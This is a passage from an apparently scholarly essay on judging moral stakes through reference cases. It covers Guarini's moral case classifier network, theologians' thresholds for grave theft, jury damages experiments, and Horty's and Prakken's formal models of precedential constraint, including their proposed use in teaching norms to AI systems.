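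Guarini treats the killing, the wounding and the request as permissible. Yet someone defending the killing could partly support their case by comparing it with the wounding, whereas comparing it with the request would be "almost perverse". Guarini's explanation is that killing and wounding still count against what the group does, even though saving everyone outweighs them. If the need to save everyone cancelled the badness of killing, the killing should resemble the request as closely as it resembles the wounding.

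This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the badness of killing disappears whenever killing is justified. Dancy doesn't have to think so, and Guarini concedes that on the moderate view killing can still count against the act in the cave. He still objects to how Dancy identifies a default. According to Dancy, the way a feature counts needs explaining only when it departs from its default. But Guarini finds that colleagues who approve of killing the man press him to explain why the killing should still count against the act at all.

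The extreme view, that nothing a person learns about killing in one case carries over to another, is harder to defend. Guarini argues that if it were true, people would have to store every verdict separately and would not know how to judge a new case.

### A network that learned from cases

Dancy suggested in 1999 that artificial neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles. Sunstein (2001) argued in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* that computers could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the principle that links two cases, though he limited this claim to the technology of the time. Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network he called the Moral Case Classifier.

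In every case the network receives, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive such as revenge or a consequence such as saving many innocent lives. The network takes in the case one phrase at a time through 8 input units. It builds a representation of the whole case in 24 hidden units, with another 24 units as short-term memory, and a single output unit classifies the act as permissible (1) or impermissible (−1). Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

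The training set included four cases in which someone escapes an imposed burden by allowing another person to die, which Guarini labelled permissible, and four in which someone escapes one by killing, which he labelled impermissible. The network classified all 33 test cases of each kind in line with these labels. It had learned to separate cases like Jill's two without a stated rule.

Guarini then looked at the hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and the network had arranged these points without any instruction about which cases were alike. To measure how close a case is to a group, he used the Mahalanobis distance,

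D = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)),

where x is the case, m is the centre of the group and S is its covariance matrix, which records how far the group spreads in different directions. With only one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations between the case and the average.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but Guarini found that the case's position was closer to the permissible cases. He thinks something similar may happen in people who condemn abortion after rape yet feel the force of Thomson's comparison, and that it may make them more willing to change their minds.

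Guarini's explanation is that killing and freedom have opposing effects throughout the network, with freedom stronger in the hidden units and killing stronger at the output. Two further tests support this. The network classed "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible on its own, and it answered "permissible" when Guarini replaced the verb with a blank, so that Jill does something unspecified to Jack and escapes a burden. These regular effects would be hard to explain if the network had treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole.

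So the network does seem to have learned something like contributory standards. This result is weaker as evidence against Dancy, because a network can learn that a feature sometimes reverses direction only if the labels in its training set contain such reversals. Guarini also chose the phrases, so the network never had to separate relevant features, such as killing, from irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week. It learned how to combine features that a philosopher had already picked out as relevant, and picking them out is a large part of premise 3. Guarini calls the model "toy-like" and allows that a different measure of distance might give different neighbours.

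The network also learned only verdicts. It gives −1 to a killing for money and would give the same −1 to a killing that makes many innocent people suffer. Its internal map is no better a measure of stakes, because many lives can be at stake at either end of the map's main axis. In general, features such as revenge and the suffering of innocents move a case towards one end, and features such as self-defence move it towards the other.

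### The same features, a different question

Premise 3 has to change when X changes. Suppose X is "a great deal is at stake" instead of "Jill may free herself". A great deal is at stake in the first case because Jack's life and nine months of Jill's depend on what she does, and the same is true in the second. The injection may prevent the verdict from carrying over, but it leaves the stakes roughly the same.

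The stakes may not be exactly equal, because stakes may include wrongs as well as harms. If Jill wrongs Jack by killing him but not by leaving him, the stakes are somewhat higher when her choice is whether to kill him. Anyone comparing stakes has to decide whether to count wrongs separately, and listing the harms will not settle that.

Consent raises the same problem. A surgeon who amputates a leg is doing her job if the patient agreed and committing a grave assault if he refused. The patient loses a leg either way, so consent reverses the verdict but doesn't change the size of that loss, though a patient who refused has also been wronged. With a tattoo, consent changes the harm as well, because a design that delights the person who chose it would disfigure someone who was held down. Consent therefore doesn't belong on a permanent list of features that matter only to verdicts.

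Two cases can have similar stakes but differ greatly in what is permissible, as Guarini's cave shows. Suppose twenty people will die unless the man moves. The version in which asking him is enough is almost useless for deciding whether killing him is permissible. But it is a close match for judging the stakes, because the same twenty lives depend on the request and on the killing, though in the killing they are weighed against the man's. A casuist who searched only for the case with the most similar verdict would overlook it.

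Other features affect the stakes but hardly affect the verdict. It is wrong for a scientist to invent the results of a drug trial, whether a hundred patients will take the drug or a million. Someone collecting cases to teach research ethics could leave out the number of patients without loss, but anyone who later wanted to compare stakes using the collection would need that number.

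## Grading seriousness against reference cases

A penitent who confessed to stealing usually knew that he had done wrong. The confessor had to decide how grave the sin was, which depended largely on how much the man had taken. Courts do something similar when they have found a company liable and must decide what it should pay. Both confessors and courts grade how serious a wrong is after it has been established. This is closer to judging stakes than what Strong or the Tennessee judges did, although the wrong being graded has already been done.

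### A day's wages

Catholic theologians divide sins into mortal ones, which shut the unrepentant sinner out of heaven, and venial ones, which do not. In the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Theft* (1912), Joseph Delany explains that theft is by nature a mortal sin but is often venial, particularly when the thief takes something of little value. Theologians call an amount large enough for mortal sin "grave matter".

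Delany's clearest reference case is the theft of a day's wages from an ordinary artisan, which is "unquestionably" a mortal sin. One purpose of property is to keep the peace between individuals, so a theft is grave if it destroys that peace and gives the owner good reason for great sorrow. A trifling sum is enough if the victim is a beggar, and the amount required also varies with the time, the place and whether the thief is the owner's child. Theologians call a sum judged grave in this way "relatively grave matter".

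A day's wages makes a good benchmark because most people can imagine losing one. It also tends to keep up with prices, unlike a fixed sum of money. According to Delany, economists thought money had lost 30 to 40% of its value over the previous century.

On its own, though, the relative standard is very lenient towards people who rob the rich. Suppose an artisan earns $2 a day and a factory owner $1,000. If a day's income were the only test, a clerk could take $900 from the owner and commit a venial sin. Theologians would not accept this, because they thought that if such thefts were minor, people would stop trusting one another and lose their reason to work. They therefore added an absolute sum, and held that anyone who steals that much sins mortally, however rich the owner is. If r is the relative sum for a particular owner and a is the absolute sum, a theft of s is grave when

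s ≥ min(r, a).

With a at $10, the threshold is $2 for the artisan and $10 for the factory owner.

The theologians agreed that they needed both standards, but they could not agree on a figure. Delany reports figures of $6 for Italy, $8 for Belgium and $7 to $10 for England. He suggests $10 to $15 for the United States, where money bought less, while the theologian Palmieri, writing in Europe, would go as high as $20. The highest figure is only about three times the lowest, and differences in prices explain part of the gap. Any of these theologians could have told a confessor that stealing fifty cents from a millionaire was venial and stealing $500 was mortal.

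The absolute sum caused more trouble than the artisan's wages because the harm it measures is harder to show. An owner can tell people how much a theft hurts him, and the relative standard measures that loss. The absolute standard measures what everybody loses if thefts of that size become acceptable, which a confessor could not show by pointing to a millionaire who had lost $12.

Small thefts raise another problem, because a servant who takes a few cents every week never takes a grave amount at one time. Delany says her thefts add up to a mortal sin if she always meant to reach a large sum, if she hoards the money, or if she steals again without a long gap. Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that small thefts never add up. Under this rule, the confessor compares the servant's running total with a fixed benchmark, which prevents the drift that occurs when people compare each case only with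 the one before it.

The theologians' scale has only two grades, so stealing $20 and emptying a bank both fall in the upper one. The scale also relies on thefts differing mainly in the value of what the owner loses, so a day's wages can't be used to judge how serious a broken leg is.

### Putting a price on a broken leg

American juries have to grade seriousness in dollars. They can award money for a victim's pain and suffering, and if the defendant behaved badly enough, they can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. They get little help with either amount. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) point out in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that lawyers are not allowed to tell a jury what other juries have awarded.

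Comparison usually comes afterwards, when judges review the award. A judge who finds it excessive can order a new trial unless the plaintiff accepts less, and some courts decide what is excessive by looking at awards in similar cases. State judges can sometimes raise an award that is too low, but federal judges cannot.

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, discuss the best-known review of this kind, *BMW of North America v. Gore*. BMW had sold a doctor a repainted car as new. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's supreme court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court still found this grossly excessive. It considered how reprehensible BMW's conduct was, the ratio of the award to the harm (500 to 1), and the penalties for comparable misconduct. The state's maximum fine for deceptive trade practices was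 $2,000.

That last step is a comparison with a reference case. A rough comparison was enough because the award was a thousand times the fine. The justices did not need to know whether selling a repainted car is exactly as bad as other deceptive practices.

Lawyers in some countries have a much better idea of what an injury is worth than lawyers in the United States do. A columnist on FindLaw, a legal website, claims that a German lawyer with a car accident case worth 200,000 marks would not ask for 400,000, because no one would believe him. The columnist could not honestly call a plaintiff in the United States crazy for demanding $1 billion, because the right jury might have awarded it.

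### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

Sunstein and colleagues wanted to know why American punitive damages awards are so hard to predict. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short stories about injured customers who sued companies. The stories came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in how badly the customer was hurt. In every version, the company already had to pay $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely it should be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages.

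Men and women, rich and poor, and Black, white and Hispanic respondents ranked the stories in almost the same order, though women were slightly more severe than men. The median correlation between different groups' average punishment ratings was 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing twelve people's answers at random and taking the median. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated it with newly drawn jurors, and checked how well the two sets of judgements matched. They also tried larger juries.

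| What the jurors were judging | Correlation, 12 jurors | Correlation, 30 jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Outrageousness | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Two juries would probably agree on how severely to punish a company but could easily choose very different sums. In the story that drew the highest punishment ratings, the middle 95% of simulated juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

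Psychologists have seen this pattern in experiments on loudness. If nobody tells listeners what number to give the first noise, one may call it 10 and another 200. When they hear a louder noise, the first listener may say 25 and the second 500. They agree that it is two and a half times as loud, although their numbers differ widely. Experimenters usually prevent this by giving everyone the same number for the first noise, called a modulus. Jurors have no modulus for punitive damages. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), a more technical account of the same experiment, describes jurors' erratic dollar figures as typical of judgements on a scale with no upper limit.

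One remedy is to ask jurors only how severely to punish and let someone else convert the answer into money. Sunstein and colleagues tried this with a conversion formula based on all their respondents. In 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings came closer to the whole group's median award than the juries' own dollar figures did. In the median version, the error in the juries' dollar figures was more than twice as large as the error in the converted ratings. They also proposed, but did not test, having jurors rank the new case among example cases chosen in advance. This would be much like Jonsen's taxonomy, with a dollar amount attached to each ranked case.

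The respondents read short summaries, heard no lawyers and never discussed the cases. When Kahneman and colleagues later ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 people, discussion made the awards even more erratic. It raised large awards and lowered small ones. Exxon, which has an interest in limiting punitive damages, paid for the 899-person study. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the dollar awards is so large that it is hard to attribute to the sponsor.

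### Outrage is only half of it

The agreement in Texas was mostly about how badly companies had behaved. When the researchers made a customer's injury worse without changing what the company did, the outrage ratings stayed the same, the punishment ratings rose slightly, and the average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. The outrage ratings are therefore of little use for judging how much was at stake, because a company can be equally careless whether a child is scratched or loses an eye.

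In their 2001 paper, Sunstein and colleagues separated the two. They had a small group of Princeton students rate how severe the harm was in each story, without telling them how it had happened. They found that a simple formula predicted the awards quite accurately:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behaviour × severity of the harm × translation factor.

The translation factor is another name for the modulus, the number that turns a feeling about punishment into money. If two jurors agree about the company and the injury but one's translation factor is ten times as large, her award will be too.

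Severity is the part of this formula closest to stakes. The researchers say that people broadly agree on it when the harms are of one type. For example, people tend to agree that pain is worse when it lasts longer and that an injury is worse when the victim is very young or very old. This gives some support to using reference cases for stakes, but much less than you might infer from the 0.99, because that figure is for ratings of punishment, which mix harm with blame.

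### Showing jurors other cases

If jurors lack a starting point, telling them about earlier awards should help. Michael Saks and colleagues tested this in 1997 with awards for pain and suffering. They told some mock jurors the average award for the type of injury in question, and others the range that contained 80% of such awards, both the average and the range, or the awards in four similar cases. Sunstein and colleagues report that each kind of information greatly reduced the variation between jurors compared with no guidance, and they think each gave the jurors the missing modulus.

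This supports using reference cases, but it's unclear why they help. Jurors who saw an average award had no case to draw an analogy with, so they may have just learned the typical amount. Jurors who saw four examples may have compared the injuries carefully, or they may have just picked an amount in the middle of the four, and either could have reduced the variation.

A bad set of examples could also make everyone agree on the wrong amount. Bavli and Mozer (2019) tested this in a large randomized trial, reported in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*. They found that information about earlier awards made new awards much more consistent and had a comparatively small effect on their size. This held even when they deliberately showed people awards from cases that did not match the one being judged.

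Even poor examples can help. Suppose the right award for an injury is $300,000. Without guidance, juries give anything from $30,000 to $3 million. With badly chosen examples, they give between $350,000 and $450,000. Every guided jury gives too much, but by at most $150,000, while an unguided jury can be off by as much as $2.7 million.

In real cases, however, nobody knows the right award. Bavli and Mozer quote the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who asks why earlier awards should guide later ones if the earlier awards were arbitrary. Courts would then treat like cases alike but get all of them wrong. The experiments cannot resolve this objection, because they measure how much awards vary and shift, not whether they are right.

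Past awards are also suspect as a reference because lawyers often learn about them from commercial services that publish verdicts. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* describes a comparison with court records that found these services favour cases with large awards. Someone who took their reports as typical would overestimate what juries usually award for an injury.

A more troubling distortion comes from bias in how people perceive pain. In *Biased Evaluation of Pain and Suffering Damages*, Gilboa and Kricheli-Katz (2025) varied the apparent race and gender of people with head and knee injuries and found that participants thought White victims suffered more. If earlier juries did the same, a jury that follows their awards will repeat the bias, even if none of its members share it. Anyone who builds a set of reference cases should therefore check whether similar injuries have similar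 grades regardless of who the victim was.

### When the cases are of different kinds

All the stories in the Texas experiment were about injured customers. In 2001, Sunstein and colleagues reported a study in which people had to compare different kinds of harm. They gave 1,035 people from the same county three pairs of legal cases, each with one physical injury and one financial loss. In one pair, a child is hospitalized after a childproof safety cap fails, and a company sells repainted cars as new to a leasing agency. In every case, the company responsible had already paid $500,000 in compensation.

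Each person first judged one case alone. They then saw the other case from the pair, said whether that company deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it on the same scale. On average across the three pairs, the median award for an injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. People's moral judgements can depend on the order in which they meet cases, but being judged second cannot fully explain this increase, because the awards for financial losses did not change significantly when they came second.

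The researchers call these changes "judgment reversals", although the term covers changes in size as well as in order. Their explanation starts with how people use words such as "large". Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small without concluding that eagles are bigger than cabins, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, someone who reads only about the safety cap compares that case with other injuries, and someone who reads only about the repainted cars compares that case with other frauds. Neither notices that injuries are generally worse than frauds until shown both cases.

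This is harmless with the word "large" because everyone understands the convention. But the jurors' dollar awards shifted much as their ratings did, even though a dollar should mean the same thing for a hospital stay and a repainted car.

The same experiment included a test closer to judging stakes, because there was no wrongdoer to punish. People said how much they would pay towards a public cause, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers or protecting dolphin breeding grounds. They offered considerably more for the human cause when they had just considered the environmental one, while their offers for the environmental cause fell slightly or stayed about the same. Blame cannot explain this, so people's sense of how much something matters also seems to depend on what they compare it with.

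Sunstein and colleagues think people judge better when they compare cases side by side, because the comparison reveals an important difference that they overlook when they see only one case. This is plausible for the child in hospital. But comparing categories can also be too crude. The researchers accept that a trivial injury is not as bad as a huge financial loss, and someone who has just noticed that one case involves physical injury and the other money may pay too little attention to how large each harm is.

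They also reject the obvious reform of showing juries cases from other categories. Jurors could not take in all of them, any small selection would be arbitrary, and a lawyer who chose the comparison could push the award up or down. They would rather have judges review awards against a wider range of cases, but warn that judges tend to stay within categories too.

People also agree less when they compare across categories. Everyone may accept that murder is worse than assault and that assault is worse than libel, but comparing an accident in which someone loses four fingers with one that kills 10,000 migratory birds is much harder. Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court, was once asked why the sentencing commission had not put all crimes in a rational order. He said "We couldn't" and invited anyone who doubted it to rank the crimes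 and see whether their friends' lists matched.

The hospital consultant from the opening example could make the same mistake as the jurors. If she compares the doctor's lie only with other lies, it may seem fairly serious, since the doctor is deceiving a sick man about his own body. If she compares the wandering patient only with other infection risks, such as an outbreak on a children's ward, the risk he poses may seem fairly ordinary. She could then give both cases a 6 out of 10, even though she would never call them equal if she compared them directly.

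A separate set of reference cases for each kind of harm would make her ratings steadier but wouldn't correct this. She would also need pairs of cases that link the sets, such as a lie and an infection that most people who have considered both regard as about equally serious. Such pairs are hard to find, and if she picks a bad one, every comparison that relies on it will be wrong in the same direction.

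## Formal rules for ordering cases by precedent

The consultant's two ratings of 6 were misleading because each came from a separate set of comparisons. Judges can often do without numbers, because once a court has held that one fact outweighs another, later courts can follow that ruling without knowing how much either fact weighs. Since the 1980s, researchers in computing and law have tried to state exactly what past decisions require in a new case. They study verdicts, usually about who should win a lawsuit, but their definitions work for any question with two answers, including whether the stakes in a situation are high.

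Much of this research goes back to HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley developed with Edwina Rissland to argue trade secret disputes. A factor in such a dispute might be that the defendant bribed one of the owner's employees. A dimension might be how many outsiders the owner had told, or how strictly the owner guarded the premises. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes how HYPO searched its stored cases for the best precedents on each side.

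Suppose an owner won his case even though he had told ten outsiders his secret. An owner who has told only five can cite that precedent, because he kept his secret better. The defendant can reply that the earlier defendant, unlike him, got the secret by lying, or he can cite a case that an owner lost. HYPO produced the arguments for both sides but did not determine who should win, as Prakken (2021) notes in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*.

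HYPO left open the question of when past decisions allow only one answer. The philosopher John Horty proposed two models to address it, the result model and the reason model, and has since written a book on the subject, *The logic of precedent* (2025).

### One precedent and two new cases

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee sorts requests into "high stakes" and "not high stakes". A dying patient asks the hospital to destroy his frozen sperm, although his wife hopes to use it. The committee notes two factors in favour of "high stakes", and one against: the act is irreversible and affects a third party, but the patient consents. It calls the case high stakes and gives irreversibility as its reason.

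Two more requests arrive. In the first, one man asks a surgeon to amputate his healthy finger. This is irreversible and physically harmful, though he consents. In the second, a patient agrees to pay a nonrefundable $20 booking fee. This is also irreversible, but he consents and the sum is small.

In the result model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for its outcome. Let X be the factors in the precedent and Y the factors in the new case, with H marking those that favour "high stakes" and L those that count against it. The committee must call the new case high stakes if

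Xᴴ ⊆ Yᴴ and Yᴸ ⊆ Xᴸ,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, the new case has every high-stakes factor that the precedent had, and no low-stakes factor that the precedent lacked. This is an a fortiori argument, and it ignores the reason the committee gave.

In the reason model, the committee's reason matters. By calling the sperm case high stakes because it was irreversible, the committee ranked irreversibility above the opposing factor present, which was consent. Any reason that includes irreversibility, such as irreversibility plus physical harm, also ranks above consent. Later committees may decide as they like as long as they don't reverse a ranking. If R is the committee's reason, the new case must be high stakes if

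R ⊆ Yᴴ and Yᴸ ⊆ Xᴸ.

Prakken's simple way to apply either model is to list the differences that would justify departing from the precedent. If there are none, the precedent decides the new case.

| New case | Relevant differences, result model | Relevant differences, reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Finger | No third party affected | None, so it must be high stakes |
| Booking fee | No third party affected; small sum | Small sum |

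The finger case shows why the reason model is stricter. To call the case low stakes, the committee would have to cite consent, the only factor favoring that result. It would then be ranking consent above irreversibility and physical harm together, although it had already ranked irreversibility alone above consent. The result model lets the committee decide either way because the sperm case affected a wife and the finger case affects nobody else.

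Neither model determines whether the booking fee is low stakes, because the committee has never compared irreversibility with a small sum. But under the reason model, the committee may not call the fee low stakes because of consent alone, since that would reverse its ranking. It has to mention the sum. A single precedent about frozen sperm cannot justify calling the fee trivial, though most people would do so at once.

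The committee has used no numbers. Someone who thinks moral considerations have weights could read its ranking as an inequality in which irreversibility weighs more than consent by some unknown amount.

### What the committee has to supply

A body like the national commission, whose members agreed on cases but not on reasons, could use the result model straight away but would have to settle on a reason for each case before using the stricter reason model. Prakken mentions Adam Rigoni's version of the reason model, in which a case can have several reasons. That version might suit a divided committee better.

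Even if a committee records its reason, a later committee could reinterpret it. When deciding the finger case, the later committee could say that the stakes in the sperm case were high because the act was irreversible *and* affected a third party, so the precedent doesn't apply to the finger. Mullins (2026) points out in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* that courts do this. English judges once held employees rather than their employers liable for injuries to fellow employees, and the House of Lords avoided that doctrine by limiting the old cases to workers engaged in the same activity.

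Mullins proves that if later courts can restate every precedent as narrowly as its facts allow, the reason model turns into the result model. He regards such restatement as a limited form of overruling, because the facts and outcome of the old case still bind. He also thinks the way later cases treat a precedent can make some readings of it hard to avoid, though this pressure is informal. It may be enough to constrain judges, who have to defend a new reading in public. It is less reassuring for people who grade their own cases and would rather not stop work to ask for help, since they could narrow each inconvenient precedent as it came up.

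The committee also has to decide how to treat missing factors. The finger affects no third party. If the committee treats that as a reason to call the stakes low, the finger has a low-stakes factor that the sperm case lacked, and the reason model no longer forces an answer. Prakken proves that this choice never changes what the result model requires, but it can change what the reason model requires. There is no general rule for making the choice. Mullins observes that bribing an employee counts against a defendant in a trade secrets case, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count in his favour. A factor may also be missing from the record only because nobody checked for it.

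In both models, a factor always points in the same direction, and adding a factor for an outcome never weakens the case for it. Guarini could accept the first assumption, but Dancy would reject it. The second can fail even for plain physical danger. Nerve agent exposure and a large dose of atropine are each grave emergencies on their own, but atropine is a standard treatment for nerve agent poisoning. A committee that listed both as high-stakes factors would have to rate a patient with both as at least as serious a case as a patient with only one. It would be better to list the danger to the patient as the factor instead of each chemical.

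### Bracketing a case from above and below

Small and large sums are points on the same dimension, and treating "small sum" as a factor hides how small the sum is. Suppose the committee also grades billing errors by how much the patient loses, measured in days of the patient's wages for the same reason that theologians measured theft that way. It has judged a loss of 100 days' wages to be high stakes and a loss of half a day's wages not to be.

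In the result model, a case must follow a precedent if it is at least as favourable to the precedent's outcome on every dimension. A loss of 150 days' wages must therefore be high stakes, and a loss of a quarter of a day's wages must not be. A loss of ten days' wages falls between the two precedents, so the committee could decide it either way, and either decision would narrow the range of undecided losses. If the committee decides it is high stakes, only losses between half a day's and ten days' wages remain open.

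The committee never has to say where high stakes begin. Prakken considers this an advantage, because people often find it hard to say at what value a dimension starts to favour one side. In his model, people need only say which direction of change favours which outcome. That is easy for money lost, since a larger loss is worse than a smaller one if nothing else differs.

Brackets work less well with two dimensions. Suppose three patients each lost 100 days' wages in the first precedent, and twenty each lost half a day's wages in the second. If a new error costs one patient 200 days' wages, the first precedent does not bind, because the new error affects fewer people. The patient's loss is twice as large, but the model does not let a larger loss make up for fewer victims. A weighting function would let the committee make that trade, but people might dispute the weights.

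The committee can extend a precedent by saying what would have been enough for the same decision. Prakken gives the example of people who move abroad and ask to change their home country for tax. A court grants the change to someone who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of his income there, and adds that 12 months would have sufficed at that percentage. Another taxpayer has spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% of her income there. In the result model, the court could refuse her because her stay was shorter. In Prakken's model, the court must grant her request because of its earlier statement. The hospital committee could likewise say that 30 days' wages would have been enough for the same three patients, which would lower its upper bracket from 100 days to 30.

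When Horty first added dimensions to the reason model, it became equivalent to the result model, as he reports in *Modifying the reason model*. A court could say that 12 months were enough, and a later court could still turn down someone with 24. He has since revised the model to avoid this.

### When precedents conflict

A set of cases, or case base, is consistent in the reason model if its decisions never rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. Suppose a different committee decides that destroying the frozen sperm of a man with no partner, at his request, is not high stakes, because he consents. That committee ranks consent above irreversibility, which contradicts the first committee's ranking.

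These two decisions are compatible under the result model. The single man's request affects no third party, so it is weaker than the first case, and the committees can classify the two cases differently. The result model allows more disagreement because each precedent constrains later decisions less.

But it can break down too. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two precedents that violate the a fortiori rule, because a defendant won with a weaker case than a defendant who had lost. One precedent then requires a third dispute to go to the plaintiff, while the other requires it to go to the defendant. In the reason model, if every new decision had to leave the case base consistent, a single contradiction would rule out every decision.

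Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops Horty's suggestion that courts may tolerate the contradictions they inherit but may not add new ones. She proves that a court following this rule always has at least one permitted answer.

Under this rule, the hospital's committee must still call the finger case high stakes. To call it low stakes, the committee would have to rank consent above irreversibility and physical harm together. The second committee never did that, because its case involved no physical harm, and doing so would contradict the first committee's ranking in a new way. If another single man asks the hospital to destroy his sperm, the committee may decide either way, since both rankings are already in the case base.

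Canavotto would resolve some of these open cases by counting. One decision is better than another if it contradicts fewer precedents and has at least as many supporting it. In the single man's case, each answer has one precedent for it and one against, so the count is tied. Counting would also be risky with an uncurated case base, because ten nearly identical decisions by one committee would outweigh two careful decisions by others.

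Lawyers also settle conflicts between precedents by the date of each decision and the rank of the court that made it. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) includes both factors in its model, which can therefore disregard a decision that has since been overruled, or one made in ignorance of a binding authority. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* also uses time and rank to resolve conflicts.

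A hospital could adopt similar rules and let the senior committee prevail. This would give staff a single answer, which is what a court needs. But staff would learn little about the stakes, because seniority does not make a committee better at judging how much consent matters. If two thoughtful committees disagree about the single man, their disagreement helps show how uncertain the stakes are, and staff may be better off knowing about it than following the higher-ranking committee.

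### How much stays open

The hospital example has five factors: irreversibility, an effect on a third party, physical harm, consent and a small sum. They can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The case of the dying man settles 4 of these in the result model and 8 in the reason model. If the committee then decides that the booking fee is not high stakes because the sum is small, that decision settles another 4 in the reason model, bringing its total to 12.

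Real disputes have more factors. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) analyzes trade secrets law using 26 factors, which allow about 67 million combinations. A lawyer who dislikes a precedent can nearly always find a factor that distinguishes it. The reason model reduces this problem but is far from solving it.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* recommends dividing a dispute into smaller issues, such as whether the owner took measures to protect the secret, and applying precedents to each one. An issue that depends on two yes-or-no questions has only four possible combinations of answers. Fewer than 150 precedents would then settle all of trade secrets law as the article represents it, even in the result model.

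The hospital could divide up stakes in the same way, by asking separately how bad the harm is, how likely it is, and whether anyone can undo it. It would then need far fewer precedents, but it would have to decide how to combine the answers. Even people who agree that the sperm case is high stakes may disagree about how to do that.

A related method, abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, settles open cases by starting with a default outcome and treating precedents as exceptions to it. The method does not record which side a factor favours, and it sets aside any precedent with a factor that the new case lacks. If the default were "not high stakes" and the sperm case were the only precedent, both the finger and the booking fee would be judged "not high stakes". *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) combines this method with language models,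 for cases that nobody has broken down into factors.

When precedents are few, the default for unfamiliar situations matters a great deal. An unsupervised agent that treats them all as low stakes will sooner or later go ahead with something disastrous, while one that treats them all as high stakes would ask for help even with minor matters such as booking fees.

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) drops the single default because it could bias the answer. It gives stored cases numerical strengths between 0 and 1 and chooses the outcome with the strongest support. This settles more cases but requires bringing back numbers. The strengths measure how well the cases support an answer, so the answer "high stakes" could have very strong support even when the stakes are not especially high.

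### Norms built one decision at a time

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, which he sees as a more modest task than making rules. He describes the process as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". No judge has to foresee every case, and judges who have never met can contribute to the same ranking.

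Canavotto, Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit want to give machines norms in the same way. Canavotto presented the idea at a 2023 seminar, using a robot childminder as an example. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues edited the seminar's report, *Normative Reasoning for AI*.

Suppose a father tells such a robot to stop two children wrestling at the top of the stairs, because one of them could fall. The robot stores the factors, the decision and the reason. It does not need a general rule about wrestling. If the children later wrestle on the lawn, the father's reason does not apply. Their grandmother can add her own decision, and if it contradicts the father's, the robot can use Canavotto's rule to avoid adding new contradictions.

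This is attractive because the adults can teach the robot by judging situations as they arise, and can trace what it does back to a decision one of them made. But the robot has to recognize the factors for itself. If it doesn't notice the stairs, the father's precedent doesn't help, however carefully he stated his reason.

The engineer Cristinel Mateis, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and Horty are working on a related project called AXAIS. According to WWTF, a Viennese science fund, they aim to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

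The childminder proposal is about what the robot should do. To teach it about stakes, the adults would have to answer a different question, such as whether a situation is serious enough to interrupt them. Even those answers would be an imperfect substitute, because they would also depend on what the adults were doing. A father might want to hear about a grazed knee while he is reading the paper but not while he is driving, though the injury is the same. The robot would learn more about stakes if he said how serious the graze was and decided separately when he wanted to be disturbed.

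### Order without distance

The result model orders cases as well as sorting them into two groups. When one case has all the high-stakes factors of another and no extra low-stakes factors, it supports a "high stakes" classification at least as strongly. This rule orders some cases before anyone has classified them, but it leaves many pairs unordered. For example, it doesn't order the finger and sperm cases, because the finger case involves physical harm and the sperm case affects a third party.

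Precedents add to this ordering. Once the committee has called the sperm case high stakes and the booking fee not high stakes, it has ranked the first above the second. It has also ranked every case that must be decided the same way as the first above every case that must be decided the same way as the second. But the ranking would be the same whether the gap between the two cases was twofold or ten-thousandfold.

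This is a serious limitation for the consultant with one hour left. If precedent requires her to rate both the wandering tuberculosis patient and a power failure in intensive care as high stakes, she knows that each deserves attention but not which should get the hour. Counting factors won't help her, because one factor may stand for a death and three others for minor inconveniences. Counting the precedents that support each rating won't help either, because a hundred committees can agree that a case is barely high stakes.

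She could compare cases more finely with more grades. The committee might set up five, each meant to have about ten times as much at stake as the one below, and use precedents to decide whether a case belongs in at least the second grade, at least the third, and so on. An awkward case might then fall between the third and fourth grades, which would be a usable order-of-magnitude comparison. But the factor of ten comes from the committee's definition of the grades. Its members would have to agree that the reference cases in neighbouring grades are about ten times apart, and neither of Horty's models gives them a way to check.

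## Programs that match a dilemma with resolved ones

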